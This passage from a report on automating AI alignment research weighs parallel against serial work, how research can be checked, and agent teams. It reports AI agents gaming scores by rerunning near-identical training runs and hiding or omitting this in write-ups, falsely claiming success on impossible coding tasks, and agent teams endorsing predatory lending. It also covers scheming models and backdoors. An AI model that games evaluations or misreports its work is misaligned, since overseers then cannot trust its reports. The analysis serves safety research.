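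Google Cloud advises running fewer candidates at once if many of them fail. In the fighter example, a low chance of success instead justified building more prototypes when they were cheap. The two cases differ because AlphaEvolve can use each result to improve its next proposal, whereas the Air Force learned nothing about the next design from a failed prototype.

### Teams may behave worse than their members

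*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks where a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. Ten tasks involved advising a client, and two involved writing software. The teams did better on the business goal in every task, and worse on ethics.

In one task, a bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers because it recognised this as predatory lending. A team of agents running the same model proposed finding customers in poor areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. On scales from 0 to 1, the team scored 0.8 for business, compared with 0.1 for the single agent, and 0.35 for ethics, compared with 1.0.

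The division of work explains part of the difference. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, concentrated on those jobs. In the software teams, no agent kept track of the ethical goal for the whole system. Some agents raised concerns, but others ignored their emails or left them out of later conversations.

Unlike these teams, the AARs had no specialised roles, and each worked on complete methods. But a research team that divides one project among specialists could have a similar problem if each agent tries to raise its own score and none checks whether the final method is safe. Shen and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on safety tests of single agents and need to test the team as well. The gap in ethics between teams and single agents depended on the model, and was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5 on all the advisory tasks.

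## Can the results of alignment research be checked well enough?

In both Anthropic studies, a program scored every method. Much alignment research has no such score, so people have to judge whether a result is right and what it means. If they can do this reliably, a team can let agents try hundreds of approaches and keep the good ones. Otherwise, more results may only make an unsafe model look safer.

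### Is research easier to evaluate than to produce?

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. Under his plan, AI would produce most of the research while people concentrated on evaluating it. This would speed up research only if evaluating a result took much less work than producing it.

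Leike thinks that checking work is easier than doing it in many areas of life. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play well, and buyers can compare two phones without being able to build either. In computer science, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems take far longer to solve.

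Academic papers are the closest comparison. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. When the conference had two committees judge the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept or reject 77% of them. Leike considers that level of agreement impressive, given that reviewing takes about 1% of the effort of writing.

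Kirgis and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that peer review is unreliable, because a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. With an acceptance rate of about 23%, this is consistent with the two committees agreeing on 77% of papers. Two committees that each accepted 23% of papers at random would agree 65% of the time, so the observed agreement is better than chance, but not by a wide margin. Agreement also doesn't prove that either committee was right, since both may share a mistaken view.

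Leike admits that there are exceptions. Shoppers can't tell whether a food supplement works, so poor products often flood the market. Work designed to mislead may also be much harder to evaluate than honest work. For example, someone who controls only the randomness in a training run can plant a hidden backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. But Leike points out that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, even a human researcher who found a solution would be unable to convince the others that it worked.

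By January 2026, in *Alignment is not solved*, Leike was relying more on areas that already have a usable measure. These include weak-to-strong supervision, measured by PGR, and the behaviour of released models, which Anthropic tests with simulated audits. Anthropic had spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria and made little progress. Leike still expects people to understand the work of an AI researcher of human ability, because alignment is their own field. In April, Leike added that most alignment research takes research taste to evaluate. The team therefore had its agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, because a solution would help people supervise that kind of research.

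If agents turn out to have poor taste in choosing what to study, Leike suggests letting them try many things, filtering the findings, and having agents replicate the most interesting ones. This parallel strategy depends on how good the filter is. Replication exposes lucky results, but like averaging repeated tests, it doesn't expose a flaw in the experiment's design.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replies that checking is not easier in general. He argues that the example of NP proves little, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is that anyone can write a program that eventually halts, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will halt.

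Defenders of Leike's position answer that people can reject a program they can't follow and ask for a simpler one. They also point out that a security flaw may be very hard to find but easy to confirm once someone has described it, so AI reviewers could look for flaws and people could confirm them. But this works only for flaws that a reviewer reports. If an AI reviewer reports no flaws, people can't easily tell whether the work is sound or the reviewer missed something. A safety assessment depends heavily on such negative findings, because its main claim is that the model has no hidden goal.

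A comment on Leike's earlier proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, adds that rewarding research for looking promising to reviewers also rewards research that fools them. This is the same problem as with methods that fool a benchmark, but with human reviewers in place of the benchmark.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces most of a wider disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to how easy it is to verify solutions. Wentworth thinks that if verification is generally easy, people can safely delegate difficult work, including alignment research.

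### Why alignment is hard to measure

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI, 2026) makes a detailed case that evaluation could fail. It sets aside deliberate sabotage by agents and argues that even well-meaning agents could lead people to release a dangerous model.

In one plan, each generation of agents helps to align the next. Researchers and agents combine their results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the model, and it helps to assess its own successor. Small risks add up over generations. If each assessment had an independent 2% chance of clearing a scheming model, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be 18%.

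Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria, and experts agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria but may still be easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't write down the rule for deciding. Fuzzy tasks are worrying when they are also hard to supervise.

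Alignment researchers can't directly measure what they most want to know. They can make a model better at programming by training it, testing it and trying again, but they can't safely test whether a powerful model would cause serious harm if it had the chance, because they would have to give it that chance. They therefore rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, studies of weaker models and probes of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much a good result on a proxy reveals about the model's behaviour when the stakes are high.

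*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) makes a similar division. Agents may soon be able to design and run most alignment experiments, but choosing what to measure is closer to conceptual work and could remain hard to automate for longer.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers also misjudge proxies. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-generated research may be harder to find:

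- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people rarely make, so reviewers may not look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model that it is taking a test.
- Agents that share weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes.
- Agents produce so much research that reviewers can't trace how the results depend on one another.
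- Aligning a superhuman model may require arguments that no human can follow.

In developers' own tests on impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily. They may become harder to catch, depending partly on how quickly evaluation methods improve.

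Scientists often correct poor judgement through further experiments. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea, and the delay did little harm. In alignment, people might discover a mistake only after releasing a misaligned model, when it could be too late to correct the mistake.

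This argument is strongest for failures that stay hidden until a model can do serious damage. Users soon notice if a chatbot agrees with everything they say, and its developers can fix that in the next version. Trial and error can therefore work for many ordinary failures, as long as fixing them doesn't hide the more serious ones.

Anthropic took the argument into account when it chose the problems for the August study. The agents worked on failures with public benchmarks, so their scores didn't depend on a reviewer's fallible judgement. That makes it easier to compare methods, but someone still has to judge whether doing well on all the benchmarks is enough to call a model safe.

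### Ten papers that share one assumption

Even if every paper is sound, people can still combine them wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how models behave, such as the persona selection model, according to which training brings out one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate.

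They give no figures, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the team initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming. Each paper reports one test, which the model passed. A model that isn't scheming always passes. The theory has a 90% chance of being right. If it is right, a scheming model passes each test half the time, independently of the others. If it is wrong, the tests can't detect scheming, so a scheming model always passes too.

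A scheming model then has a 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 55% chance of passing any one test. If the team treats the ten papers as independent, it will calculate the chance of passing all ten tests as 0.55^10, or about 0.25%. But the theory is either right for all the papers or wrong for all, so the true chance is 0.9 × 0.5^10 + 0.1, or about 10.1%.

If p is the chance that a scheming model would pass every test, the probability that this model is scheming is p/(1 + p):

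| Papers | Estimate if the team assumes independence | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 23% | 25% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0006% | 9.1% |

The team underestimates the risk by a factor of about 36 with ten papers and about 14,000 with twenty. The correct estimate never falls below 9.1%, because no number of tests based on the theory can rule out that the theory is wrong.

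This mistake is easier to make when execution takes little time and effort. A team that needed months for each paper might stop at two, when the error is still small. Agents could write twenty in a week, and each would make the model look safer. There would also be more possible connections to check, since ten papers form 45 pairs that might share a flaw and a thousand form almost 500,000. Checking every pair might still not be enough, because a group of papers can be connected even when no two of them are.

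More research helps if it tests something new. If the team based five of the ten papers on a second, unrelated theory that was also 90% likely to be right, the correct estimate would fall from 9.2% to 1.6%. If all ten shared one theory but other evidence raised confidence in it from 90% to 99%, the estimate would fall to 1.1%. Either change would lower the estimate more than thousands of further papers based only on the original theory.

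A team can do this only if it knows what the papers have in common. Some connections are obvious, such as a shared technique, but others may appear without warning. If a new model learned to influence its own training, the results of every paper that relied on this being impossible could be invalidated at once. Leike agrees that correlated errors are a concern, but expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they can correct agents that share a mistake.

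### What happened when agents worked on open questions?

Kirgis and colleagues tested how well agents do research that can't be scored automatically. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about the characters that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives unfamiliar kinds of data.

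The two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 is a strong accept. The agents began well. Their literature reviews impressed the graders, and they had ideas similar to the original authors' first ideas. But they rejected those ideas after weak tests on small sets of examples, many of which they had made up. One agent had set aside about 42 hours for exploring different methods but settled on one after five. The other tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its grader called "a huge leap".

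The agents also had AI reviewers. One, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds and raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. But it listed the most serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing their approach. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

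The AI reviewer might therefore be a useful screen for a team that runs many agents on the same question. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewer distinguishes good papers from bad ones or rejects everything. A team would have to test it on good papers before relying on it.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had almost all the same problems, so the choice of model and software doesn't fully explain the result.

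*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI with a clearer measure of success. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 chip-hours to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

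Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from chance differences. Their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Both also exaggerated how new their methods were. Owen and Bye conclude that people would need to check all such research carefully, which reduces the benefit of having agents do it.

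Kirgis and colleagues found no comparable cheating. Their agents started with attractive claims and withdrew them when the tests failed. One possible reason for the difference is that Epoch AI asked for a higher score, which repeated runs can produce, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a convincing paper.

Newer models did better on Epoch AI's task, but they had probably seen the human method during training. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt that method without disclosing this in its write-up. This gave it the highest score among the models, but it still fell short of the original method.

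In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions within a broad area and produced five complete papers. AI reviewers rated the papers borderline or better for a small workshop but not good enough for a main conference, and gave them low scores for novelty. Nobody had compared these reviewers' scores with human decisions, so the ratings are weak evidence of quality.

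These tests measure agents working almost alone, and agents can be very useful before they can work that independently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets a METR investigation as showing that AI has already at least doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. This measures progress in capabilities, where researchers can test more directly whether a change has worked, so it doesn't show that alignment research has sped up as much.

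### Can people get better at checking?

AI can help people evaluate work. In an experiment that Leike describes, people who read an AI model's criticisms found 50% more flaws than people working without them. At that rate, a reviewer who would have found 40 out of 100 flaws would find 60 and still miss 40.

Scalable oversight refers to methods for helping people supervise work they couldn't judge well alone. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about whether a result is correct, and a person may need to judge only the step on which the argument depends. Bowkis and colleagues see two difficulties. Breaking a problem into smaller questions helps if each is easier to judge than the whole, but some of them will still require judgement on which experts disagree. Existing methods also don't include a way to combine answers that may all be wrong for the same reason. In the example above,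 a judge could correctly approve all ten papers and still estimate the risk at 0.25% instead of 9.2%.

Another option is to train agents on tasks that people can grade and hope that the skill generalises to tasks they can't. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design a new experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent will learn to predict the wrong thing, even though the two tasks seem closely related. Researchers would also have to grade the new experiment to know whether the skill had generalised, and they started with no way to do that. A good theory of how training generalises could help, but nobody has one yet.

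Bowkis and colleagues also suggest condensing a large body of research into a few new studies that capture what it found. A separate agent would read only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the full collection. The accuracy of its predictions would be the studies' score. An expert who needed two days per paper would spend 2,000 working days reading a thousand papers, but only 20 reading ten condensed studies. The score measures how faithfully the new studies represent the old ones, so if all thousand papers share a false assumption, the condensed studies could repeat it and still score perfectly. But with so few studies to read, an expert would have time to examine the assumption.

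Researchers can test all these remedies on problems with known answers. They could ask non-experts to judge work that experts can grade, or give agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. One team could also hide errors in a collection of papers and have another look for them, to estimate how many errors get through. However, planted errors may be unlike the ones that agents make by accident.

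### Carlsmith's case for automating the research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). Making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of work in a short time, and human researchers are slow and scarce. Carlsmith's goal is an AI that does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. It could achieve what people would have, but much faster.

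Carlsmith explains in the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research* that the case depends on what kind of research is needed. Some tasks have a metric to improve. Others resemble ordinary science, where experiments give researchers plenty of feedback but don't settle everything. Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" only for work that experiments and formal methods can do little to check. Einstein's relativity doesn't count, despite its new concepts, because physicists could test its predictions.

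Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Companies will also have strong commercial reasons to make AI reliable at science in general. He is cautiously optimistic that researchers can build the AI they need without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. The least reliable part would be work that resembles philosophy or predictions about the distant future, where people have a worse record.

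One critic objects that ordinary science also depends on noticing when an experiment doesn't measure what the researchers think it does. The critic had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal, about one millisecond and about ten. Both measurements were repeatable, so repeating the experiments wouldn't have resolved the conflict. The critic thought one of them rested on a false assumption and had measured something else.

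Carlsmith answers that once an AI suggests such an explanation, researchers can probably test it. The critic replies that they can test only the suggestions they receive. If an AI says that a paper is missing nothing important, they have no easy way to confirm it. Carlsmith accepts that this is a problem but thinks other sciences have it too, so it doesn't show that alignment is especially hard to automate. But Bowkis and colleagues emphasise that other sciences can usually survive a missed error and correct it later, a difference from alignment that Carlsmith's answer leaves out.

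Carlsmith agrees with another commenter that research on making AI more capable may be easier to automate than alignment research, because developers can judge capabilities by revenue and try again after a failure. Carlsmith therefore considers it extremely important to be able to slow the development of more capable AI, even if automated alignment research succeeds.

Carlsmith suggests that agents could continue their research while people review it, with people stepping in only when they find a problem. Review would then not hold up the work, but agents may have built many results on an error by the time someone finds it. For example, if reviewers are a month behind, agents could already have used a flawed honesty test to choose which of several hundred methods to keep.

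## Which alignment work needs time rather than more researchers?

Even if reviewers kept up with every agent, some research would still be slow because each step depends on the result of the one before. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for theoretical work on alignment, argued that alignment research is likely to run short of serial time. Adding people can relieve a shortage of labour without making up for a late start on work that takes decades.

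### Soares's toy model

Soares supposes that learning to align advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are in four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them.

Forty people could finish everything in 25 years. Four would each take a long piece, and the other 36 would each complete five short ones. Four thousand people would finish the short pieces sooner but would still need 25 years for the long ones.

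If advanced AI is 26 years away, the forty people have one year to spare. If some piece of research completes all 900 person-years of short work but also brings advanced AI two years closer, nine-tenths of the alignment work is done, but the long pieces will finish a year too late. Soares was answering researchers who justify work on AI capabilities by saying that it advances alignment more than it advances capabilities. In this model, such work can be fatal even if it completes all the alignment work that could have been divided among more people.

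Soares's clearest example of work that many people could share is studying how an existing AI system thinks, because a large group with good tools for looking inside the system could make observations at the same time. The main example of serial work is finding the right concepts for describing minds and goals. Soares compares this to Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, and doubts that either could have happened without someone spending years alone reworking the basic ideas. Much current alignment research falls in between. As a rule of thumb, Soares expects work to be easier to share if it is close to observing today's models, and harder if it depends on a good theory.

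Soares also thinks that fields often form around slightly wrong concepts, which only a new generation of researchers replaces. If alignment needs three such changes, five years won't be enough, however large the field becomes. The 25-year figure is only an illustration, but Soares considers it optimistic for such work.

### More copies or faster agents

Soares wrote about people. This report extends the argument to AI agents, assuming that they can do all the work that people can.

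| Workers | Years for the short pieces | Years for the long pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 184 people | 5 | 25 |
| 10,000 agents that work at human speed | 5 | 25 |
| 184 agents that work ten times faster | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| The same, if a fifth of the original time was spent waiting | 1.4 | 7 |

Extra copies of an agent save no more time once every piece of work has a worker, but faster agents shorten both kinds of work. The last row includes time that an agent can't shorten, such as waiting for a training run. If waiting takes up five of the 25 years, an agent that works ten times faster finishes the other 20 years of work in two, for a total of seven years.

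Cheap execution mainly lets a team run more agents at once. When the price of an agent-hour falls tenfold, the team can run ten times as many agents, but each works at the same speed as before. Agents do save some serial time, because they write code quickly and don't stop at night. Working around the clock at human speed, an agent could finish work that would take a person 25 years in a little over six.

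But these savings apply only to work that agents can do well, and Soares's long pieces of work consist mostly of finding the right concepts rather than execution. If a theorist spends one day a week on programming, an agent that did all of it instantly would cut 25 years to 20. Cutting it to 2.5 would require agents to do the conceptual work too, and people to judge that work as quickly as agents produced it, which may be hard. If agents could do the conceptual work, theory might speed up more than experimental work, because theorists spend little time waiting for chips.

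Faster agents may also bring the deadline closer. If they sped up all AI research tenfold, advanced AI would arrive in 2.6 years instead of 26, and the long pieces of alignment work would take 2.5 years instead of 25. The team would still finish in time, but its margin would shrink from a year to about five weeks.

### Do alignment researchers build on one another's work?

In a later essay, Soares argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning a team four times as large doesn't finish in a quarter of the time. Each new researcher with a strong vision tends to start a new line of work. Soares doesn't see how Paul Christiano's research speeds up Eliezer Yudkowsky's, and thinks John Wentworth's doesn't speed up either of theirs. Assistants and operational support might make one such researcher about twice as fast. Soares tried several ways to get research leaders to work in the same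 direction, and all failed.

Soares considers this normal for a young field, since the range of possible ideas is wide. But it could mean that recruiting more people hardly brings a solution closer. In a second toy model, every researcher's line of work succeeds after exactly 30 years. The first solution then arrives 30 years after the first researcher starts, however many others join.

One reader objected that research doesn't take a fixed time. If the time is random, the first result tends to come sooner when more people start. This reader assumed an exponential distribution with an average of 30 years, so the average wait for the first of n independent researchers to finish is 30/n years. Another reader pointed out that each line of work may still need some minimum time. The last column of the table combines the two ideas by assuming a minimum of ten years followed by a random period that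 averages twenty.

| Independent researchers | Always 30 years | Random, averaging 30 | Ten-year minimum, then random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 10 | 30 | 3 | 12 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.3 | 10.2 |

The times in the middle column are too short, because an exponential distribution makes success as likely in the first month as in any later one. With a hundred researchers, that column has the first solution arriving in less than four months. The last column seems more realistic. There, going from one researcher to ten saves 18 years, but going from ten to a hundred saves less than two more.

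Other readers replied that most lines of work will probably fail, and that nobody can tell which ones until someone has tried them. In that case, more researchers improve the chance of finding a solution even if they don't find it sooner. If each line takes 25 years and has an independent 5% chance of success, twenty lines have a 64% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 5% for one line.

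With a deadline in 26 years, those twenty lines would all have to start now, because a team that tried one and waited for the result would have no time for a second. Long serial work therefore strengthens the case for a parallel strategy, as slow tests did in the batch model, even though adding researchers can't shorten any single line.

### Can theory be divided?

Critics also questioned whether anyone can identify the serial work in advance. Soares's advice to protect serial time is easiest to follow when a planner knows which problems are serial and who should work on them, but a team may learn this only by doing work that many people can share. For example, a team might run fifty quick experiments on honesty and find that a model can be honest under one existing concept of honesty but not under another, which would reveal a theoretical problem that nobody knew about.

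A related criticism is that all of Soares's historical examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics. Engineering often speeds up when more people join, as it does in wartime. Defenders of Soares's view answer that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that large numbers of engineers could help with the details once someone has worked out how to solve it in principle. In a discussion of Soares's second essay, one reader warned against remembering only the large engineering programmes that succeeded, such as Apollo, and listed Japan's Fifth Generation computer project among those that failed.

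How much alignment research must be done in sequence depends partly on whether the field needs new concepts. Some critics think that today's methods, improved by trial and error, may be enough to align the systems that developers build. If so, the work that Soares expects to take a long time may be short or may not exist. Wen and colleagues made measurable progress on weak-to-strong supervision in five days without a new theory of minds. Their result supports the critics on problems where progress can be scored, but it is little evidence about failures that nobody can yet measure.

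Alignment researchers have also discussed how to speed up theoretical work that seems serial. One suggestion is to take over a theorist's other tasks, from cooking to searching the literature, and to provide experts who can answer questions immediately. This would shorten the work without dividing it among researchers. Another is to form hundreds of small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, in the hope that about 1% of them succeed. Another participant noted that this runs many serial efforts side by side without dividing any one of them.

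Its proposer also guessed why researchers so rarely combine their efforts. Even among competent people interested in the same topic, perhaps one pair in 200 to 1,000 thinks about a new problem similarly enough, and gets on well enough, to make each other more productive. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, so at those odds the chance of at least one good match is between 4% and 20%. Soares's attempts may therefore have failed more because the right colleague is hard to find than because of the problem itself.

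Agents might avoid this difficulty, because a team can copy an agent and its notes, and the copy will approach the problem in the same way. Ten copies could work out ten consequences of one new idea on the same afternoon. But they would also share the original agent's blind spots and be poor at finding the new angle that Soares expects from a new generation.

### How the parts of a problem fit together

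Whether extra workers help depends on how the parts of a problem affect one another. Loch and colleagues studied this in the last part of their 1999 draft, using the example of a door that must close and lock. If one component closes the door and a separate one locks it, a designer with three options for the first and two for the second needs at most five tests. If both functions share components, the designer may have to test all six combinations.

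The difference grows quickly with more parts. Loch and colleagues repeat the economist Herbert Simon's example of a safe with ten dials and 100 settings on each. A thief who can test only whole combinations faces 100^10 of them. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one by one, which takes about 500 attempts on average.

Suppose a method for reducing deception has several parts, such as the training data, the training objective and the length of training. Each part has ten equally likely options, only one of which is right. The table shows the average number of rounds needed to find the right options when the team tests one option for a part each round, or one whole combination if the parts can't be tested separately.

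| Number of parts | Independent parts | Each part depends on the one before | Every part affects every other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 11 | 50.5 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 16.5 | 500.5 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 22 | 5,000.5 |

In the first column, different people can work on all the parts at once, so the longest part sets the total time. In the second, the team has to settle the data before starting on the objective. In the third, a failed test rules out only one combination and doesn't show which part was wrong.

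Loch and colleagues conclude that the cost of testing grows more slowly than the number of parts if the parts are independent, in proportion to it if they form a chain, and exponentially if every part affects every other. For independent parts, their formula counts a single test per round when the team tests one option at a time, as if one prototype could test every part. But if each part needs its own test, the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of parts, and only the time grows more slowly.

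Cheap execution helps differently in each case. If a team could test everything at once, four independent parts would take one round and 40 tests. Four parts in a chain would also take 40 tests, but they would need four rounds, because each part has to wait until the one before it is settled, however many agents the team has. Four parts that all affect one another would take one round and 10,000 tests. At $3 a test, that is $30,000, and six such parts would cost $3 million. If the price of a test fell tenfold, the same budget would cover only one more part.

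Loch and colleagues add that even independent parts lose much of their advantage if a single function depends on all of them. A team would then have to test whole combinations for that function. The safety of a finished model may well be such a function. Researchers can develop an honesty method and a defence against jailbreaks separately, but training a model on both may have effects that neither has alone.

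### Two proofs from 2026

Mathematics was Soares's main example of serial work, and in 2026 teams of agents made rapid progress there. Part of the reason is that a computer can now check each part of a proof separately. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how automated proof-checkers let people break a problem into small pieces, solve each one, and combine them knowing that every piece is correct.

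The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speed. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents proved that it can. The proof took about 88 hours, and a computer-checked version took another 17. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. If all of them had run the whole time, they would have worked for 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time human work.

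OpenAI mixed parallel and sequential work. It assigned some groups of agents to prove that smooth flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. It also set easier problems, including the corresponding one for the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction. Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours. After that, OpenAI judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems, and gave them the Euler solution. Once the groups had explored various approaches, OpenAI shared the most useful ideas from each group with the others.

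The Euler result is particularly relevant to Soares's argument because no agent had more than about 50 hours to follow any chain of reasoning, little more than a working week for a person. So at least some hard theory takes far less calendar time when fast agents do it. OpenAI didn't repeat the work with fewer or slower agents, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from the number of agents and how much from their speed or skill.

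Some steps in the chain were also taken before the run began. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had realised that an often-overlooked part of the equations might be enough to make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked on this idea for about a year, with help from AI. They made slow progress until 15 August, when they solved a version of the Euler problem. OpenAI began its own effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two of the great open problems had been solved. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work. But its agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and the rumours were a sign that a solution was within reach.

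The second case concerns finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetry. The original proof that mathematicians had found all of them ran to about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 people. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents to rewrite the proof in the formal language Lean. The work took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines.

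Formalizing the classification of finite simple groups in Lean was much easier to divide than the original research, because the agents knew the parts from the start. The initial blueprint that Cureton, Ilin and colleagues gave the agents, shown in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, was based on well over a hundred published works. An agent that needs a theorem from another part can work from its exact statement before anyone has finished proving it.

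The mathematicians who found the original proof had no such plan. In 1954 Richard Brauer proposed studying simple groups through elements that cancel themselves out when applied twice. Nine years later, Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every simple group outside the simplest family contains such an element, which made Brauer's approach central to the rest of the programme. Nobody knew in 1954 what the remaining work would be, so even a hundred agents with a perfect proof-checker couldn't have divided it up.

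The agents found 34 significant places where the published record needed correcting, and the work also produced a new result in group theory. The published argument for one major theorem had a flaw, so the project used a different argument. In a formal proof, replacing an argument leaves the other parts unchanged as long as the theorem's statement stays the same.

Both cases weaken the claim that theory must take decades. But the agents had an exact goal and a mechanical way to check their work, and mathematicians had already developed most of the concepts. The serial work Soares describes is largely the work of reaching that stage. For alignment, someone would first have to define precisely what it means for a model to be honest, and show that the definition captures what people care about. A proof-checker could confirm a theorem about the definition, but it couldn't confirm that the definition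 is the right one.

### When a team does worse than one agent

Dividing up a task that has to be done in order can make the results worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on six kinds of task, using 260 combinations of task, model and team structure. Teams and single agents had roughly equal computing budgets, so each team member had less compute than an agent working alone. Some teams had a coordinator, some had members who talked to each other, some had both, and in others the agents worked separately until another agent combined their answers.

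| Task | Single agent's average score | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, and the ranges cover the different team structures. In financial analysis, one agent could study official filings while another read the news and a third assessed the effects on the business. Planning in Minecraft often took only a few steps, each dependent on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team divided these steps among different agents, although only the crafting was a real task, and then used much of its budget on messages.

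Kim and colleagues rated the financial and planning tasks as almost equally complex, so complexity alone doesn't explain why teams did so well in finance and so badly in planning. They attribute the difference to sequential dependence. Single agents' starting scores may also explain part of it. Adding agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent already scored above about 45%, as it did in planning but not in finance. However, single agents also scored above 45% on the software tasks, where teams lost far less, so a high starting score is unlikely to explain the whole drop in planning.

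The teams were dividing a single attempt at each task, so these results don't show that parallel strategies fail on sequential problems. Even where agents worked separately, the program joined their answers without comparing them or choosing the best. A research team that gives each agent the whole problem and keeps the best result avoids most of the messages, as the automated alignment researchers did. The fixed budget also matters less when execution is cheap, because the team can give every agent as much computing as a single agent would have had.

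The experiments used teams of at most four agents, and models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in scores on data it hadn't been fitted to, but it correctly predicted the best team structure for 87% of the combinations held back for testing. Newer models may coordinate better, but they may also do more of these tasks well alone, which would leave less for a team to add.

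### Finding the longest chain

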